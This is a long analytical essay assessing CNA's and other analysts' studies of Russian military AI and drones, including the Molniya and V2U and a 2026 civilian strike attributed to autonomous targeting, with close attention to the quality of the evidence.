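CNA did find Russian claims of AI and autonomy. Two months earlier, Bendett and Edmonds had noted that Kalashnikov's drone subsidiary Zala advertised AI in its operating systems and that the Lancet was sold as "highly autonomous", but they found little technological evidence to confirm either claim. The phrase "has not identified" is therefore best read as "has not confirmed".

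### Bendett's 2024 study

In May 2024 Bendett reached a similar position in a longer study for CNAS. Bendett writes that the war had often shown a significant gap between what Russia said about its military capabilities and what it could do, and that the same was probably true of AI. Bendett also says that less public data had been available since the invasion, which made the state of Russian military AI difficult to assess.

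The study still relies mainly on public statements and analyses in Russian-language media, including articles by serving and retired officers. Like the 2021 report, it is therefore weak on what Russian machines can actually do, which is where Bendett expects the gap to be. One of the main documents, a 2014 robotics programme, is classified. Bendett writes that it "no doubt" discusses autonomy and AI, which is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one.

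Access to Russian documents could sometimes improve. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in weapons in July 2022, and the concept became public at the United Nations in March 2023. An analyst following only the Russian press might have missed it.

Bendett's summary is less cautious in places. Bendett warns that it is often hard to establish whether Russia has used AI-enabled weapons, but then says that the military "is enabling" loitering munitions, drones and some ground robots with capabilities that include AI. That may describe development rather than use in combat, but a reader could easily quote it as a finding about the battlefield.

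### Checking or labelling?

CNA's analysts check which machines are present and what they are made of. Bendett and Edmonds compare the Russian ministry's videos with photographs of captured drones, so they have evidence from both sides that the Orlan-10 was in wide use. They check numbers less carefully. They warn that Russia's claim to have shot down more than 1,400 Ukrainian drones by early July 2022 may be inflated, but then say that the many videos from Ukrainian drones "probably support at least part" of it. Those videos show that Ukraine was flying many drones, but not how many Russia had destroyed.

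CNA had also published its expectations two days before the invasion, so its analysts could later test them. *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2023) again sets out which systems they had expected and which had appeared. This checks the forecast against what happened, although seeing a drone in Ukraine does not show whether it uses AI.

In its newsletter, CNA mostly labels Russian claims rather than verifying them. In August 2022 it explained that Russia's defense ministry published combat videos partly "to maintain popular support for the war". It then wrote that one video "highlighted" that no more than five minutes passed between a drone sending coordinates and a rocket strike. CNA had told readers why the ministry might exaggerate, but it offered no independent evidence of the timing.

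Sometimes CNA's analysts had relevant evidence and did not use it. In July CNA relayed a Gazeta.ru article. According to its headline, Ukrainian electronic warfare could not even see Zala drones. CNA softened this, writing that the drones had a well-encrypted link that was harder to jam. That same month Bendett and Edmonds listed Zala drones among the Russian models that Ukraine had been shooting down. A drone can resist jamming and still be shot down, but the losses would have been worth mentioning beside a claim that Ukraine could not see the drones.

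CNA treated claims about AI the same way. On 7 February 2022 it ran a feature on the Su-57 fighter in which the manufacturer, Sukhoi, said AI played a vital role in the aircraft. In September CNA summarised an interview with Dmitry Novikov, director of the Institute for Control Problems at the Russian Academy of Sciences. Novikov said there were no neural networks in aviation, because nobody could guarantee they would keep an aircraft within safe limits. He may have meant only flight controls, and Sukhoi may have meant some other kind of AI. CNA published both statements without comparing them.

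## How does CNA compare with other analysts, and was it right?

CNA was right that Russia would not become a leader in AI research. It was worse at predicting how useful simple, cheap AI would become on Russian drones, and two of its authors overrated the Russian army before the invasion. Other analysts reached a similar view of Russian weakness, but several read the same Russian sources as CNA, and some cite CNA.

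### Four other studies

*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk 2023), by Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, covers mostly the same topics as CNA. The Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg published it as part of a project that the German armed forces fund, so it has defence funding, as CNA does. Anna Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze 2022), written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, is narrower and covers what Russian leaders and officers want from military AI. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote a paper on Russian military AI in command systems and another on drones, titled *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026). Chatham House's 2021 volume on Russian military technology has a chapter on AI.

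| Study | Main evidence | Finding on Russian military AI | Connection with CNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House, 2021 | Russian statements and news, counts of research papers | All drones remotely operated, except prototypes | Bendett is a co-author |
| Nadibaidze, 2022 | Official statements, press, military journals | Automation is ahead of machine learning | Refers readers to Anya Fink, a CNA co-author |
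| Zysk, 2023 | Official documents, Russian press, budgets, Western studies | Few systems deployed, "early stages of maturity" | Five of 142 footnotes cite CNA |
| Bondar, 2026 | Telegram channels, Ukrainian soldiers, recovered drones | Simple AI in mass use, one drone probably fully autonomous | Links to a LinkedIn post by Bendett |

Zysk cites CNA in five footnotes. Four cite the 2021 report, usually alongside other sources, on subjects such as the jobs Russia wants drones to do. The fifth cites CNA's 2022 paper as the only source for the government's measures against the brain drain, although CNA had said that paper was not a sourced document. The study's argument about money does not rely on CNA. In 2019 an official Russian plan estimated that AI would need 56.8 billion rubles over four years. Zysk reports that by December 2022 the government had cut the figure to about 24.6 billion over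 seven years.

Chatham House is closer to CNA through its six authors, who include Bendett and Zysk. Zysk's biography lists a role in a Russia forum at CNAS, Bendett's other institution.

The other studies vary a good deal in technical depth. Nadibaidze is the most careful about terms, distinguishing automated systems, which follow a script, from autonomous ones, which work without detailed rules and are therefore less predictable. Nadibaidze also points out that nobody had established whether the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was operating autonomously in Libya, where a United Nations panel said it may have picked its own targets. Newspapers called it the first killer robot. Zysk is looser, and writes that the Granit, a Soviet-era anti-ship missile, had AI algorithms on board.

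Bondar gives the most detail about the machines, naming the computer, circuit board and neural network inside one of them, but makes at least one technical slip. The paper describes a drone as running YOLOv5 and recognising objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". YOLOv5 is an object detector that assigns the objects it finds to classes.

### Why agreement between them is weak evidence

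Chatham House and Zysk both report that Russia tested more than 600 weapons and other pieces of equipment in Syria, 200 of them "next-generation". The figure comes from Russian officials, so the second study adds no evidence to the first. Zysk's footnote cites a TASS report on a statement by the defence minister, along with two other articles whose headlines give 320 types of weapon and "over 200 new weapons". The counts may differ because the total grew as the campaign went on.

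A more important finding, that Russia is further ahead in automation than in machine learning, has a similar history. Zysk cites Nadibaidze for it, and Nadibaidze refers readers to an article by Fink for more on the distinction. Fink had just co-written CNA's report. The finding is probably correct. All three read Russian military writing for themselves, though they were reading many of the same generals in the same journals.

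If two analysts rely on the same *Izvestia* story and agree, they have probably translated it correctly and drawn a reasonable inference, but their agreement isn't evidence that the story is true. Agreement is stronger evidence when the analysts use sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

The case for Russian weakness in AI research passes that test fairly well. CNA relied heavily on Russians' complaints about their own system, while Zysk used budgets. Chatham House counted publications and found that between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many machine-learning papers as Russian researchers, and 42 times as many on computer vision. A Russian official could exaggerate a complaint to get more funding, but that would not change the number of papers in an international index.

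Evidence about weapons was much less varied until the war produced wreckage. Bondar monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed, and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers who had faced the drones. Her work is therefore the best check on CNA of the four, though it is also biased because much of the technical evidence comes from one side in the war. In *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026), a podcast from the independent Russian news site Meduza, Nadibaidze urged caution with Russian military journals and state media, and the interview also discussed whether Ukrainian assessments call for the same caution. Ukrainian assessments do call for it, at least where only Ukraine has the evidence.

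### Cheap AI in the war

The Molniya is a small fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers and civilian engineers first built it in garages, and reports of its use in battle began in May 2024. The state then paid for mass production. By Bondar's account, it cost about $300 at first, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, and in September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

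The drone uses AI only to follow a target that the operator has picked on the screen and locked onto. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the software keeps the target in view and steers towards it, but does not identify whether the target is a tank or a van. Bondar says every version in mass production has this feature, which would make it a far more common use of AI than anything in CNA's 2021 report. However, the paper's links for the guidance system and the launch figures lead largely to Russian websites, so the problem CNA had with manufacturers' claims remains.

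Bondar also describes the V2U, a drone that searches for targets by itself. Ukrainians who examined V2Us from June and July 2025 found modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have stayed in contact with the drone. V2Us from October and November had a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, but no modem or other means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and the missing modem is good evidence for that.

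The evidence for an earlier case is weaker. Bondar reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar treats this as a sign that the group made its own decisions, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

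### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the *New York Times* reported that, according to Ukrainian investigators, no human had chosen the drone's final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises their account, in which Russian operators sent the drone to the station and software trained to recognise propane tanks was meant to choose what to hit there. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up before reaching the tanks.

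Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the investigators believe this. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none sent a radio signal. They contained Jetson Orin computers, and Ukrainian officials said the one from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone should attack.

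The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. They don't show that software chose the target, because a drone using stored pictures of the ground to reach a fixed point wouldn't need a radio link either. The claim that AI made the choice depends on the code, and neither The Insider nor Meduza mentions anyone outside Ukraine who has examined it. Reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

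The Ukrainian account is plausible and fits the V2U evidence from the previous autumn. It also describes a real change in the Molniya. In April Bondar wrote that the drone could not classify objects, and three months later investigators said one could recognise propane tanks. Ukraine has its usual interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons, but it is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, so it has some reason not to make such weapons sound uniquely Russian.

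Other outlets stated the claim more simply. Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry 2026), leaves out the people who picked the petrol station. Dubow (2026) wrote in the *Moscow Times* article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone "determined targets on its own", but added that this "may be" the first such case. Both articles rely on the *New York Times*, much as the articles about 150 Russian AI systems relied on one interview.

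The Insider reports that Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The word "first" needs some caution, because Bondar's April paper said Russia was continuing to use the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody had documented well enough.

### A breakthrough that Russia did not need

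Five years later, CNA's 2021 forecast of no Russian breakthrough in AI looks correct. According to Bondar, Russian developers adapt open Western models such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and don't try to compete at the frontier. American companies made 57 per cent of the processors among 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. Dubow considers Russia a leader in applying machine learning to war but says it lags in frontier models.

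Russia did not need a research breakthrough to build the V2U. The software company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 for anyone to download in 2020, a year before CNA's report, and a Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars from a reseller. A country with weak AI research can still train someone else's network to find vehicles, so CNA's forecast about research was little help in predicting how soon Russia would do so.

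CNA failed to anticipate cheap autonomous drones, but it did not rule them out, which would have been a worse mistake. Its analysts knew that Russia wanted more autonomous drones but doubted that its industry could develop them under sanctions. They were right about the direction but too pessimistic about Russia's means, partly because they had mapped established organisations, while the Molniya came from volunteers in garages. Much of that volunteer movement grew up after the invasion, so no survey in 2021 could have listed it.

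### The army of 2022

In their 2021 press interviews, Edmonds and Bendett described a Russian army that was becoming more integrated and trying to be more flexible. The invasion of Ukraine provided evidence against that view. Russia failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine within six weeks. Bondar writes that its forces had no structured drone training at the start, that supplies were inconsistent, and that many commanders were slow to adapt. Zysk concluded from the first year of fighting that the military was still institutionally conservative.

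The army did adapt later. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a unit that both fights with drones and trains other units to use them, and in December it announced a separate branch for unmanned systems. Bondar traces much of this to volunteer schools that the ministry copied after its own training fell short. This shows some flexibility, but it took more than two years of war and much outside help, so it does little to support a judgement about the army of 2021.

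Many Western specialists made the same mistake. A 2024 CSIS study by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argued that experts had greatly overestimated Russia's army and underestimated Ukraine's. CNA's analysts were prominent among those experts. On the eve of the invasion, Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds, who helped write the 2021 report, warned in *Foreign Affairs* of overwhelming Russian force.

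In June 2022, well before Cohen and O'Brien wrote, Kofman and Rob Lee, another specialist on the Russian military, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that Russia had built an army for short, intense campaigns and had too few soldiers for a long war. This explains much of what went wrong after the first weeks, but it is a weaker defence of the forecasts, since analysts could have counted the soldiers beforehand.

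The criticism that CNA overestimated Russia applies much more to the 2021 press remarks than to its findings on AI. Those findings were pessimistic, and where they were wrong about drones, CNA had expected too little of Russia. Part of the criticism does apply to CNA's chapter on military AI, which drew heavily on the Russian military's journals and announcements. An analyst who relies mainly on such sources will know more about an army's plans than about what it does in practice.

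### The "bleak" outlook and the missing AI

In September 2022 CNA called the outlook for Russian AI "bleak". Russia's market forecasts and targets support that view for the civilian sector. Zysk reports that Russian planners had expected a domestic AI market of 160 billion rubles by 2024, but cut the forecast to 14 billion in December 2022. According to Bondar, the updated national strategy of 2024 sets a target of 60 billion a year by 2030. If the original forecast and the new target measure roughly the same market, the target for 2030 is less than half of what Russia once expected for 2024.

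Bondar is more impressed by Russia's plans, which include a target of 15,500 new AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. But Russia has missed such targets before. The stronger objection to CNA's use of "bleak" is that the Molniya reached the front less than two years later.

CNA also said in the same paper that it had not identified AI in Russian military activity in Ukraine. The Molniya and V2U came later, so neither contradicts this. Zysk does count one use of AI from the war's first year, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but it contradicts CNA's statement only if propaganda counts as military activity. Nothing in these later studies shows that CNA overlooked a working AI weapon in 2022.

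### Claims ahead of capacity

In a 2024 study for CNAS, Bendett warned that Russia's AI capabilities probably fell short of its claims. The drone maker Kronshtadt is a good example. From 2021 it promoted a combat aircraft called Grom that would command a swarm of up to ten small drones. (Kronshtadt also called these drones Molniya, but they are unrelated to the plywood Molniya.) In 2023 the company turned to another manufacturer for help with swarm software, and at a 2024 arms show it showed only a revised airframe. Ukrainian soldiers whom Bondar's team asked could not confirm that Russia had ever used such a swarm. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

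The same paper shows the risk of turning Bendett's warning into a rule. Ukrainian engineers worked out what the V2U could do by taking it apart, and no Russian sales campaign had alerted anyone to it beforehand. Analysts who discount Russian boasts will be right about companies like Kronshtadt, but this does not help them assess a weapon that Russia has not boasted about.
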